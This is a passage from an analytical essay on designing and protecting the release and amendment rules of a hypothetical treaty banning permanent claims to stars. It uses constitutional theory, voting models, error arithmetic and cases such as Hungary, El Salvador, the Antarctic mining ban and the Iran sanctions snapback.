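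Finality is a more serious difficulty. Courts will usually overturn an expert's decision only for fraud or collusion, partiality, a significant departure from instructions, or a failure to give reasons. An honest mistake generally stands, unless the parties have agreed that a court may correct a manifest error. That is tolerable when an expert misvalues a company, since the mistake costs only money. But if an expert wrongly certifies that the space trigger has been met, spacecraft may leave before anyone finds the error. It is also unclear whether an expert who reached her answer by talking to a persuasive AI would count as partial, since she might have no stake in the outcome.

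Construction companies often use a more flexible arrangement, the dispute board, usually three neutral experts whom the parties appoint when a project begins. The parties can make its findings advisory, binding until a later hearing, binding unless someone objects, or final. Under a space treaty, a finding that the condition has not been met could take effect at once, because the board can check again later. A finding that it has been met could take effect only after a second board, using its own data, reached the same result.

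## Who may change the release rule

Every mechanism described so far protects the ban only while the founders' release rule stays in force. A treaty usually also has an amendment clause, which sets out how the parties may change the text. Anyone who can use that clause can rewrite the release rule, so the founders must decide how hard the treaty should be to amend.

### The two-step loophole

Suppose the space treaty lets the parties lift the ban only if 90% of them agree, but lets a simple majority amend its procedural articles. In year 12, 60% of the states want the ban gone. They are too few to lift it, but they can vote to replace "90%" with "a majority" and then lift the ban under the new rule.

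If lifting the ban takes s votes and changing the release rule takes S, people who want release need only the smaller number. In the earlier panel of nine, a persuader who had captured five members had a 0.01% chance of lifting a sound ban under unanimity. If six members could amend the unanimity rule, that chance would rise to 34%, assuming members who favour release also vote for the amendment. Anthropic's safety policy had the same weakness, because the company could revise it.

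A bare majority could also use the loophole to preserve a mistaken ban by raising the threshold for lifting it from 90% to unanimity. A single state could then keep the ban in place.

*Legislative Entrenchment* (Posner and Vermeule, 2002) illustrates the problem using a law that bans bicycles from a park and requires a two-thirds majority to repeal the ban. A simple majority could repeal the two-thirds requirement and then the ban. Adding a second provision to protect the requirement would not help, because the majority could repeal that provision first. The paper's solution is a provision that requires a two-thirds majority to repeal either the ban or the provision itself.

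A legislature could still evade the law without repealing anything. Posner and Vermeule imagine it defining bicycles as vehicles made before 1900, fining police officers who ticket cyclists, or reopening the park as a "recreational area". Parties to the space treaty could similarly call a permanent claim a 10,000-year lease, or stop paying the inspectors. Posner and Vermeule reply that courts have to detect evasion of every kind of law. That is true, so the treaty needs a court, and whoever appoints its judges can change what the release rule means in practice.

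### California and Hungary

Until 2000, school bonds in California needed the support of two-thirds of voters, but a ballot measure could change this requirement with a simple majority. *Choosing How to Choose* (Barbera and Jackson 2000) recounts that Proposition 39 lowered the threshold to 55% and passed with 53.4%, which would have been too little to approve a school bond even under the new rule.

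In Hungary, a two-thirds majority in parliament could amend the constitution. According to Scheppele (2016), a 1995 amendment also required a four-fifths vote on the rules for drafting a new constitution. In 2010 Viktor Orbán's party, Fidesz, won about 53% of the vote and just over two-thirds of the seats, and it used a two-thirds vote to abolish the four-fifths rule. Arato argues in *Arato on Constitution Making in Hungary and the 4/5 Rule* that this may have been illegal. He reads the rule as implicitly protecting itself, since otherwise any two-thirds majority could have avoided it by repealing it first. This reading is sensible, but the 1995 amendment could have stated explicitly that repealing the rule also required a four-fifths vote.

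Molnár's *Orbán meg akarta kötni a következő tíz kormány kezét* (2026) reports that Fidesz then passed several hundred laws that only a two-thirds majority could change. These laws did not bind its successor for long, because Péter Magyar's Tisza party won two-thirds of the seats itself, as Verfassungsblog's *The Big Lie of Two Thirds Majority* (2026) describes. By July, Tisza had amended the constitution to remove the president, whom many saw as an Orbán loyalist, according to ABC News' *Hungary passes constitutional amendment to remove Orbán-era president* (2026).

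Tisza also plans a more proportional electoral system, which would make it harder for a single party to reach the amending majority (HNonline's *Maďarsku hrozí ústavný chaos. Tisza už chystá reformu, ktorá zmení politické pravidlá* (2026)). This is probably a better fix than a higher threshold, because the old two-thirds rule counted seats, and a party could win two-thirds of them with the support of little more than half the voters. The space treaty would have a similar weakness if it counted states, since three-quarters of states could contain a minority of the world's people.

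### Whether an amendment clause can amend itself

The Danish jurist Alf Ross thought that an amendment clause could not validly change itself. Suber, in *Paradox of Self-Amendment*, sets out his puzzle. Suppose a constitution's only amendment clause makes an amendment valid if, and only if, three-quarters of the states ratify it. The states use this clause to replace it with one that requires two-thirds. Ross treats the change as a logical inference:

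1. An amendment is valid only if three-quarters of the states ratify it.
2. Three-quarters of the states have ratified the two-thirds clause.
3. Therefore the two-thirds clause is valid, and two-thirds of the states are enough from now on.

The conclusion contradicts the first premise, so the inference fails. The new clause gets its authority from the old one, so on Ross's view the old clause has to remain among the premises even if the two clauses apply at different times. If he is right, nobody can lawfully change a constitution's highest amendment clause.

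Ross also argued that a clause is meaningless in so far as it refers to itself (summarised in Clark, *Self-Amendment Paradox*). The legal philosopher H.L.A. Hart answered that a clause such as "nothing in this section shall be amended, including this section" is meaningful because it also refers to other things. Suber agrees with Hart. The dispute matters for the space treaty because the remedy for the two-step loophole is a clause that refers to itself.

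Suber thinks Ross's contradiction survives every obvious attempt to remove it, but that the law can function despite it. In the United States, 47 states have amended their own amendment clauses. No court has struck down any of these changes, and no losing party has complained of a paradox. Suber thinks law is whatever people accept as law, and that it need not be logically consistent.

This is a good answer where people enforce the law. It is less reassuring where AI systems do, because a system that followed its founding text strictly might reject a properly adopted amendment as invalid. The founders should therefore state that the amendment clause applies to itself, and test how the enforcing systems respond to a change in that clause before giving them any power.

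### Hart on parliamentary sovereignty

Hart identified two things people might mean when they call a parliament all-powerful. If its power is *continuing*, every parliament can make or repeal any law, so none can bind its successors. If its power is *self-embracing*, a parliament can make laws about its own power and give some of it away for good. Hart thought the British Parliament had continuing power, because that was the rule British officials accepted.

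Britain's Acts of Union with Scotland and Ireland contained terms that were supposed to be permanent. The constitutional lawyer A.V. Dicey pointed out that Parliament overrode some of them in the nineteenth century, and he took this as evidence that it could not bind itself. Posner and Vermeule reply that these terms lasted longer than many constitutions. A binding that eventually fails may still last through the years when a society most needs it.

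States have something like continuing power over their treaties, because international law lets them end a treaty at any time if all the parties agree. OpenAI and Microsoft similarly agreed to remove the AGI clause from their contract. The founders of the space ban could try to prevent such a release by giving AI systems authority to enforce the ban even if the whole world agreed to lift it. That would be a self-embracing use of power and would amount to lock-in.

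### Self-stable constitutions

Salvador Barbera and Matthew Jackson ask which voting rules a group would keep if it could vote on them. In their model, a proposal passes if at least s of the group's n members support it, and changing s takes at least S votes. When members vote on the rule, they know only how likely they are to support the proposal. Each counts getting her way as 1 and losing as 0. A constitution (s, S) is *self-stable* if there is no other threshold that S or more members prefer to s.

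Suppose a group has ten members. Six are eager, each with a 99% chance of supporting the proposal, and four are cautious, each with a 1% chance. To choose a threshold, an eager member considers each possible number of supporters and asks whether she would probably be one of them. If exactly three people support the proposal, almost certainly all of them are eager, so her chance of being one of them is just under half and she would rather the proposal failed. If exactly four support it, her chance is about two in three and she wants it to pass. She therefore prefers a threshold of 4. By the same reasoning, cautious members prefer 8.

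| Votes to pass the proposal (s) | Votes to change s (S) | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | 6 | The six eager members lower s to 4 |
| 6 | 7 | Self-stable, since neither group has seven votes |
| 8 | 6 | The six eager members lower s to 4 |
| 8 | 8 | Self-stable |

The third row shows the two-step loophole. The second row is only just stable, because if an adviser turned one cautious member into an eager one, seven members would prefer a threshold of 4 and could adopt it. The fourth row would remain stable after the same change. S must therefore exceed the number of members who could want a change after persuasion, not just the number who want one today.

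Barbera and Jackson prove that one constitution is self-stable for every group: a simple majority for ordinary decisions and unanimity for changing that rule. But a majority threshold would give the space ban little protection. They also show that members all prefer majority rule if each is equally likely to support a change, even if that likelihood is only 1%. Such a group would vote unanimously to lower any threshold above a majority.

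This result depends on members minding both kinds of defeat equally. If they believed wrongly lifting the ban was ten times as bad as wrongly keeping it, they would have a reason to keep a high threshold. Advisers could remove that reason without discussing the ban, by persuading them that the two errors were equally bad.

### The debate on legislative entrenchment

Under a traditional principle of American constitutional law, one legislature may not bind its successors. Eric Posner and Adrian Vermeule argue for abandoning this principle because entrenchment, which makes a law harder for later legislatures to repeal, helps governments make credible promises. Lenders may charge a government less interest if a later legislature would need a supermajority to default. Members of Congress who agree that some military bases should close could commit themselves before their constituents start lobbying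 to save particular ones.

Posner and Vermeule respond to the objection that entrenchment gives the past too much power by arguing that all legislation burdens the future. If Congress replaces a park's concrete paths with gravel, a later majority that wants cyclists back has to pay for new concrete. An entrenched bicycle ban also makes cycling harder to restore, but through voting rules rather than construction costs. The legal scholar Michael Klarman distinguishes laws that unavoidably affect the future while governing the present from attempts to control the future directly. Posner and Vermeule think this distinction overlooks the present benefits of entrenchment, such as cheaper borrowing.

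Posner and Vermeule's comparison is weaker for a ban that AI systems enforce, because a determined majority can always pay to repave a path but may have no way to escape a voting rule that machines uphold. They also dismiss the fear of entrenching a terrible law, because legislatures can already do enormous harm and seldom want to ruin the future. But founders with good intentions may entrench one simply because they have not reflected enough.

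Rappaport and McGinnis (2003), in *Symmetric Entrenchment*, defend the traditional rule against majority entrenchment, arguing that such entrenchment would in effect let Congress amend the Constitution by majority vote. They would generally allow entrenchment only when a law passes by the same supermajority that its repeal would need. Requiring a supermajority for passage should produce better laws, which compensates for their being harder to repeal. Levinson and Sachs (2015) question whether the law is right to condemn only formal entrenchment when parties can also protect their policies by redrawing electoral districts or choosing judges.

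If lifting the space ban takes three-quarters of the parties, adopting it should, at a minimum, take three-quarters too. This would stop a narrow majority from binding everyone else, but it would not correct an error that nearly all the founders shared.

### Protecting the release rule

Barbera and Jackson's analysis of timing suggests that the release rule is protected enough if changing it takes at least as many votes as lifting the ban. Suppose that members already know how they will vote on the ban and that the same threshold governs both decisions. If enough of them favour release, they can lift the ban directly. If too few do, they cannot lower the threshold either. In both cases, amending the rule gives them no advantage.

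The treaty could require approval from three-quarters of the parties for any change to the ban, the release rule or the amendment clause itself. The same requirement should cover the definition of a permanent claim, the list of voters and the method of appointing any verifier. It should also cover the software of the enforcing AI systems, because a company that could update that software on its own could rewrite the release rule without a vote.

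The drawback is that mistakes in the release rule become harder to correct. The founders might have named a verifier that no longer exists, or chosen a test that nobody can pass. In *Extra-Constitutional Commitment Mechanisms* (Verfassungsblog, 2022), Oren Perez argues that societies should deliberate more strictly before adopting such commitments and should build in ways to release them. He considers these release mechanisms most critical for commitments written in code, because courts, parliaments and civil disobedience have less power over software that runs automatically.

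Suppose there is a 40% chance that the ban is mistaken and a 20% chance that the release rule is broken and would never lift even a mistaken ban. If keeping a mistaken ban forever means a loss of 100, a release rule that nobody can amend adds 0.4 × 0.2 × 100 = 8 to the expected loss. An amendment procedure that repairs a broken rule half the time would reduce the expected loss by 4. But if the procedure also gives persuaders a chance g of getting a sound ban lifted, and that too means a loss of 100, it adds 0.6 × g × 100, or 60g. The procedure is worth having only if g is below about 6.7%. The founders should therefore make the release rule hard to amend, but not impossible.

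### Changes that take effect after a long delay

The founders could also let the parties amend the release rule but make them wait 20 years for the change to take effect. A change adopted in year 12 would apply from year 32, so the majority that passed it could not use it to settle the current dispute. The Twenty-seventh Amendment to the US Constitution similarly delays any change in the pay of members of Congress until after the next House election.

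A shorter delay failed in El Salvador, where the constitution required two successive legislatures to approve any amendment. *From Term Limits to No Limits* (Olmedo, 2025) recounts how the outgoing legislature voted to drop this requirement on 29 April 2024 and the next one ratified the change on 29 January 2025. On 31 July the assembly used the new procedure to allow indefinite presidential re-election, by 57 votes to 3, in three hours and 47 minutes.

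The old rule gave critics nine months to object before the change became final. But President Nayib Bukele's party controlled both legislatures, so the second vote was not an independent check. Soon after ratification, Amnesty International warned in *El Salvador ratification of constitutional reform deepens the risk of abuses* (2025) that the ruling party now had a fast track to further changes. The amended constitution still prohibited changes to the rules on re-election, but the assembly changed them anyway. The assembly had replaced the constitutional judges in 2021, so no independent court could stop it.

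A 20-year delay, like the waiting period before repeal, would do little against advisers whom people consulted throughout it. A second vote at the end would help if opinion had changed by then. The delay must also apply to any proposal to shorten or abolish it, or opponents would abolish it first.

Delaying the repair of a broken release rule reduces the benefit of repairing it. If a mistaken ban causes a loss of 1 a year for a century, a repair that takes effect after 20 years prevents a loss of 80 instead of 100. The amendment procedure in the previous example would then reduce the expected loss by 3.2 instead of 4. The delay is worth this 0.8 difference if it lowers the chance of wrongful release through an amendment by more than about 1.3 percentage points.

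If a verifier closes down, the parties should be able to replace it immediately with the next body on a list the founders had agreed on. This exception to the waiting period should cover only vacancies, because a general power to make urgent repairs would let a majority lower the threshold immediately by calling the change a repair.

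## Combining release rules

The founders of the space ban can combine several mechanisms. They could give a council of custodians the power to veto repeal but not to start it, so that the public and the council must both favour release. This makes wrongful retention more likely. They could instead let either a public vote or a successful trial of the advisers lift the ban, which makes wrongful release more likely.

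### The arithmetic of two rules

Suppose two rules each lift a sound ban 10% of the time (f = 0.1) and keep a mistaken one 20% of the time (m = 0.2), and their errors are independent. If lifting a ban requires both rules, a sound ban ends 0.1 × 0.1 = 1% of the time, so f falls to 0.01. But a mistaken ban ends only 0.8 × 0.8 = 64% of the time, so m rises to 0.36. If either rule is enough, f rises to 1 − 0.9² = 0.19 and m falls to 0.2² = 0.04.

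The table applies the loss formula to these figures, with milder stakes than in the year-12 example. Here q = 0.5 (an even chance that the ban is mistaken), H = 10 and E = 3. In the last two columns, 0.08 of each rule's 0.1 comes from common-cause persuasion, which affects both rules together. The remaining errors are still independent.

| Arrangement | f | m | Loss, independent errors | f, mostly shared errors | Loss, mostly shared errors |
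|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One rule alone | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.80 | 0.10 | 0.80 |
| Both must agree | 0.01 | 0.36 | 0.59 | 0.08 | 0.94 |
| Either is enough | 0.19 | 0.04 | 1.01 | 0.12 | 0.66 |

Requiring both rules is the best of the three options if their errors are independent, but it is worse than having one rule once about half of each rule's wrongful releases have a shared cause. An adviser who has won over the public has usually won over the council too, so adding the council prevents few wrongful releases, and the council still blocks some rightful ones by mistake.

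In *Human Fallibility and Economic Organization*, Sah and Stiglitz (1985) analyse the same choice for a firm with two fallible managers who screen projects. They note that the two arrangements differ only when the managers disagree, so the choice depends on whether projects that split them are worth accepting on average. In the independent case above, the rules give different results for 18% of sound bans and 32% of mistaken ones. Lifting the ban after every split would increase the loss from wrongful release by 0.5 × 0.18 × 10 = 0.90 and reduce the loss from wrongful retention by only 0.5 × 0.32 × 3 = 0.48, so the ban should stay after a split.

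With shared errors, the rules disagree about only 4% of sound bans. A split then usually means that one rule has missed a real mistake, which is why accepting a release from either rule does best in the last column. The reasoning resembles the Sanhedrin's, where a lone dissent was evidence that nobody controlled the whole bench. But the founders should not rely on this reasoning, because a persuader who needs only one rule will concentrate on the weaker one, and f for that rule will no longer be 0.1.

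A second check is therefore worth adding only if it fails for different reasons from the first. It need not be very accurate. Suppose the second check lifts sound bans 30% of the time, three times as often as the first, but its errors are independent of the first's. Requiring both would give a loss of 0.69, still better than one rule alone. A council that consults the same advisers as the public adds little to a public vote, however wise its members. Inspectors who count rockets can also make mistakes, but a moral argument about unused stars is unlikely to affect their count.

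This matters more under the harsher figures of the year-12 example (q = 0.4, H = 100, E = 10). One rule with these error rates would have an expected loss of 6.8, compared with 4.0 for refusing release. Requiring two independent rules would reduce the loss to 2.0. If the two rules shared most of their errors, the loss would be 6.3, and refusal would again be the better choice.

Checks that start out independent may not stay independent. One of Sah and Stiglitz's models compares two ways of organizing a pair of managers. In the first, each manager can approve projects alone and chooses their own successor. In the second, a hierarchy, the senior manager chooses both successors. The hierarchy more often ends up with two competent managers or two incompetent ones. Similarly, if a bad government appointed both the custodians and the inspectors, it could ruin both checks.

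Founders can also combine the two arrangements. With two separate routes to release, each requiring two independent checks, f is about 0.02, m is about 0.13 and the loss falls to 0.29. Sah and Stiglitz show that enough layers of this kind would screen perfectly, even with very fallible people, as long as their judgments are better than random. Only the effort of making so many decisions prevents this. But their result requires the checks to be independent. If there is an 8% chance that persuasion sways every check at once, the loss cannot fall below 0.5 × 0.08 × 10 = 0.40, however many checks the founders add.

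### The Antarctic mining ban

In 1988 the states that manage Antarctica completed an agreement that would have permitted carefully regulated mining there. It could take effect only if every state with a territorial claim joined. Tracey's *Twenty five years of the Protocol on Antarctic environmental protection* reports that Australia and France refused and pushed for a ban instead. The result was the *Protocol on Environmental Protection to the Antarctic Treaty* (1991), which prohibits all activity relating to mineral resources except scientific research.

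The protocol combines several conditions for release. According to the official notes to Britain's *Antarctic Act 2013* (2013), changing the protocol before 2048 requires the unanimous agreement of the Consultative Parties, the states with a vote on how to run the continent. From 2048, 50 years after the protocol came into force, any Consultative Party can call a review conference. The conference can adopt an amendment by a majority of all the parties, if that majority includes three-quarters of the states that were Consultative Parties in 1991. For the amendment to take effect, three-quarters of the current Consultative Parties must ratify it, including all of the 1991 group.

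An amendment that lifts the mining ban must also include binding rules for deciding whether mining is acceptable and on what conditions. Those rules must protect the interests of both the states that claim territory and those that reject the claims. If an adopted amendment has not taken effect within three years, any party may give notice and leave the protocol two years later.

This right to leave makes a veto much less valuable. After 2048 a single member of the 1991 group can still block an amendment by refusing to ratify it, but the states that want to mine can then be free of the protocol about five years after the conference. The holdout has to choose between regulated mining and the risk of mining outside the protocol. A state that refused only to get better terms would have little to gain. But someone who wanted to end the ban would no longer need to win over everybody, because the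 majority that can adopt an amendment would be enough to give states the right to leave.

The mining ban will remain in force indefinitely unless the parties amend it by one of these routes, according to the Australian Antarctic Division's *The Madrid Protocol*. It does not expire in 2048, and Tracey says its status is often misunderstood. The parties reaffirmed their commitment to the ban in 2016. Their reaffirmation is weak evidence that the release rule works, because nobody can call a review conference yet and mining in Antarctica would probably be too expensive to tempt anyone at present.

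The requirement for replacement rules is the part most worth copying in a space treaty. Before the ban could end, a majority in year 12 would have to agree on who could claim which stars and how to settle disputes, so there would be no period without rules in which the fastest state took everything. But states that all considered the ban mistaken might argue for decades about how to divide the stars. In the example with q = 0.5, if replacement rules halved the harm of wrongful release from 10 to 5, adding them to a single rule would be worthwhile only if m stayed below about 0.37.

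The right to leave the Antarctic agreement is a poor model for space. A mine in Antarctica takes years to build, so other governments have time to see it and respond, but a state that left the space treaty could launch spacecraft within days.

### A date or a finding in the Iran nuclear deal

In 2015 Iran agreed with China, France, Germany, Russia, the United Kingdom, the United States and the European Union to limit its nuclear programme in return for an end to many sanctions. *Annex V* of the deal sets a timetable for lifting restrictions. The first sanctions would end on "Implementation Day", once the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects nuclear sites for the UN, had verified that Iran had taken specified steps. More restrictions would end on "Transition Day", which would come after eight years or when the IAEA concluded that all nuclear material in Iran was in peaceful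 use, whichever was earlier. After ten years the UN Security Council would stop considering Iran's nuclear programme.

Transition Day could therefore arrive by either of two routes. The finding gave Iran a reason to cooperate, and the date assured it that a hostile or overcautious inspector could not keep the restrictions in place forever. But a date arrives regardless of what anyone has done. The United States withdrew from the deal in May 2018, and Iran began breaching its limits in July 2019. UN restrictions on Iran's missile programme still expired on schedule in October 2023, as The Iran Primer's *Timing of Key Sunsets in Nuclear Deal* recounts, although the IAEA had never made the finding.

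If either a date or a finding is enough to end a ban, a ban that is still sound on that date ends anyway, so f eventually reaches 1 unless something else intervenes. "Whichever is later" would have made the date a minimum period and still required the finding, but Iran might well have refused those terms. The founders of a space ban would face the same tradeoff. States that fear a permanent mistake want a date that no verifier can postpone, but an adviser that wanted the ban lifted could wait for that date.

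### Snapback and the reversed veto

The Iran nuclear deal had a safeguard against lifting sanctions too early. Under the UN Security Council's *Resolution 2231 (2015)*, any state in the deal could notify the Council that it believed another was in significant breach. The Council then had 30 days to vote on a resolution to *continue* the sanctions relief. If it adopted none, six earlier sanctions resolutions would automatically come back into force. If no member submitted a resolution within ten days, the Council's president had to, so no state could get its way by keeping the question off the agenda. Before the notification, the parties could spend up to 35 days trying to settle the dispute themselves (Security Council Report, 2025).

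Under this arrangement, known as snapback, a permanent member that wanted the sanctions back could veto the continuation of relief. Normally, Russia or China could have vetoed any attempt to restore the sanctions. Galbraith (2015), in *The Security Council Resolution on the Iran Deal*, presents snapback as a way around the reverse veto, which had kept the embargo on Iraq in place.

Galbraith's *Ending Security Council Resolutions* (2015) treats snapback as one example of a clause that lets someone outside the Council end a resolution. Such a clause must specify who can activate it, by what standard, and how soon it takes effect. For Iran, any one of seven states could activate snapback if it believed there had been a serious breach, and the clause would take effect after 30 days. Galbraith argues that these clauses help resolutions pass because doubtful members know they can get out later.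 She would like the Council to use them more, but usually with a higher threshold than a single state's belief.

Even the list of seven states was disputed. In 2020 the United States tried to trigger snapback two years after leaving the deal, arguing that the resolution still named it as a participant. Most of the Council rejected this argument, and the attempt failed.

France, Germany and the United Kingdom succeeded in restoring sanctions on Iran in 2025. They gave notice in late August, and the Council voted on 19 September. Four members supported continued relief, nine opposed it and two abstained, according to the United Nations' *Security Council Fails to Adopt Resolution that Would Continue Iran Sanctions Relief*. Axios' *UN Security Council moves to impose "snapback" sanctions on Iran* (2025) describes the American, British and French votes as an effective veto, although the resolution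 would have failed anyway because it needed nine votes in favour. It mattered that the Council voted on continuing relief rather than on restoring sanctions, because Russia and China opposed restoring them and could have vetoed a resolution to do so.

The sanctions returned on 28 September, as the Arms Control Association's *Iran to Suspend IAEA Deal After UN Sanctions Return* reports. Resolution 2231, and with it the power to use snapback, would have expired three weeks later. Britain had offered to extend the resolution if Iran resumed cooperation with inspectors, dealt with concerns about its uranium and returned to serious negotiations. Russia and China wanted a six-month extension. The approaching deadline made waiting risky for the Europeans, who would have lost their only means of restoring the sanctions without Russian and Chinese consent.

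Snapback restored the UN sanctions on Iran more easily than it restored their enforcement. The sanctions returned by default, but the panel of experts that was supposed to monitor them needed new decisions, which the ordinary veto could block. According to Anadolu Agency's *Russia, China veto UN Security Council Iran sanctions panel in contentious session* (2026), Russia and China vetoed an extension for the panel in September 2026, although eleven members voted for it, and Russia repeated its position that the snapback procedure was illegal and that the resolution expired on 18 October 2025. Associated Press' *Russia and China veto US proposal for UN experts to keep monitoring* (2026) adds that the panel's proposed members had never won approval.

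The return of sanctions also did not reverse the enrichment Iran had done in the meantime. The IAEA has estimated that Iran had 440.9 kg of uranium enriched to as much as 60%, a short technical step from weapons grade. Associated Press reports that inspectors have been unable to verify the status of this stockpile since Israel and the United States struck Iranian nuclear sites in June 2025.

A snapback clause for the space ban would need to restore the inspectors and their budget along with the prohibition, and to deal with claims made during the release. Resolution 2231 protected certain contracts that companies had signed before sanctions returned, which was fair to businesses that had relied on the relief. A similar clause in a space treaty would let states keep every star they had claimed before snapback. The founders should make such claims end when the ban returns, although this would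 not help if no one could dislodge the claimants by then.

### Releasing part of the ban

Snapback reduces the harm of a wrongful release by shortening the release. The founders could also reduce that harm by lifting the ban for only part of what it covers, but a partial release can still be worse than refusing. In the example with q = 0.5, refusing release has an expected loss of 1.5, and opening everything without any check has an expected loss of 5.0. If both harms are proportional to the share opened, opening a tenth has an expected loss of 0.5 × 0.1 × 10 = 0.50 from wrongful release and 0.5 × 0.9 × 3 = 1.35 from wrongful retention. The total is 1.85, which is higher than the loss from refusing.

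A partial release helps much more if the parties learn from it. If opening a tenth reliably showed whether the ban was mistaken, they could then open the rest or stop, and the loss would fall to 0.50 plus whatever is lost by waiting for the answer. For the space ban, the parties might learn whether they keep to agreed boundaries and whether settled systems are as easy to defend as people feared. They would not learn whether leaving stars empty wrongs the people who might have lived there. So a trial can correct a mistake about the ban's consequences more easily than a mistake about its morality.

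The Security Council has tried temporary release. Galbraith's longer article mentions a 1994 resolution on the former Yugoslavia that suspended certain sanctions for 100 days if the chairmen of a peace conference certified that specified conditions held. The suspension could end within five days if the Secretary-General made certain findings. This puts a sunset clause on the release instead of the restriction, so the restriction returns if nobody acts.

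Distance makes this harder to copy in space. If a spacecraft left for the nearest star, a little over four light years away, at 99% of the speed of light, an order to turn back sent 100 days later would arrive nearly three months after the spacecraft did. The craft would have to apply the default itself, for instance by shutting down unless it kept receiving fresh authorisation from Earth. That would mean trusting software that no inspector could reach. A safer trial would let states hold and trade provisional titles for 20 years while launches remained illegal. It would show how states bargained over the stars, but not how they would behave after reaching them.

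Staged release works better if opening each stage depends on a finding about the one before. A space treaty might permit unowned research stations at first, then leases, and finally permanent title, with inspectors checking compliance between stages. Permanent title comes last because it is the hardest step to undo. If each stage opened on a fixed date instead, the parties would move on even when the previous stage had gone badly.

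In his Forethought essay, Moorhouse says a cap on early deals could limit either what anyone may own or the fraction of their own resources that people may trade away. He suggests that a cap may be more robust than voiding bad deals afterwards, presumably because nobody has to judge whether a deal was a mistake. A cap also limits the damage if every check fails together, which adding more checks cannot do. If a persuader swayed the public, the custodians and the verifier, a 10% cap would still leave 90% of the stars unclaimed.

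That protection lasts only as long as the cap does, and the same persuader could press for a higher cap. The founders would need to protect the cap as strongly as the ban itself and apply it to the total released, since ten separate releases of 10% would open everything. The drawback is that most of a mistaken ban stays in place even after everyone has correctly decided to end it.

### The five mechanisms applied to the space ban

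The table compares particular versions of the five mechanisms. The council has 15 custodians, who can veto repeal but not start it. Renewal under the sunset clause requires two-thirds of the votes. Unanimity means that every state in the treaty must agree. Once the trigger's condition is met, a majority of states may lift the ban but doesn't have to. Capture includes bribery, packing, and honest persuasion by a mistaken adviser.

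If the founders require two mechanisms to agree before the ban is lifted, a persuader has to capture the people listed in both rows, but a blocker in either row can keep a mistaken ban in place. If either mechanism is enough, the persuader can choose the easier row, and a blocker has to succeed in both. If one of the two is a sunset clause, the founders must also decide which default prevails.

| Mechanism | Who must be captured for wrongful release | Who can block a rightful release | If nobody decides |
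|---|---|---|---|
| Revocation by the later public | A majority of voters | Half the voters, or whoever can refuse to hold a vote | The ban stays |
| Custodians with a veto | A majority of voters and eight of the 15 custodians | Half the voters, eight custodians, or whoever can keep eight seats empty | The ban stays |
| Sunset clause with re-ratification | Just over a third of the votes, enough to prevent renewal | Two-thirds of the votes, by renewing the ban | The ban ends |
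| Unanimity among states | Every state's government | Any one government | The ban stays |
| Trigger that permits release | The verifier, or whoever supplies its evidence, and a majority of states | The verifier, half the states, or founders who wrote a condition nobody can meet | The ban stays |
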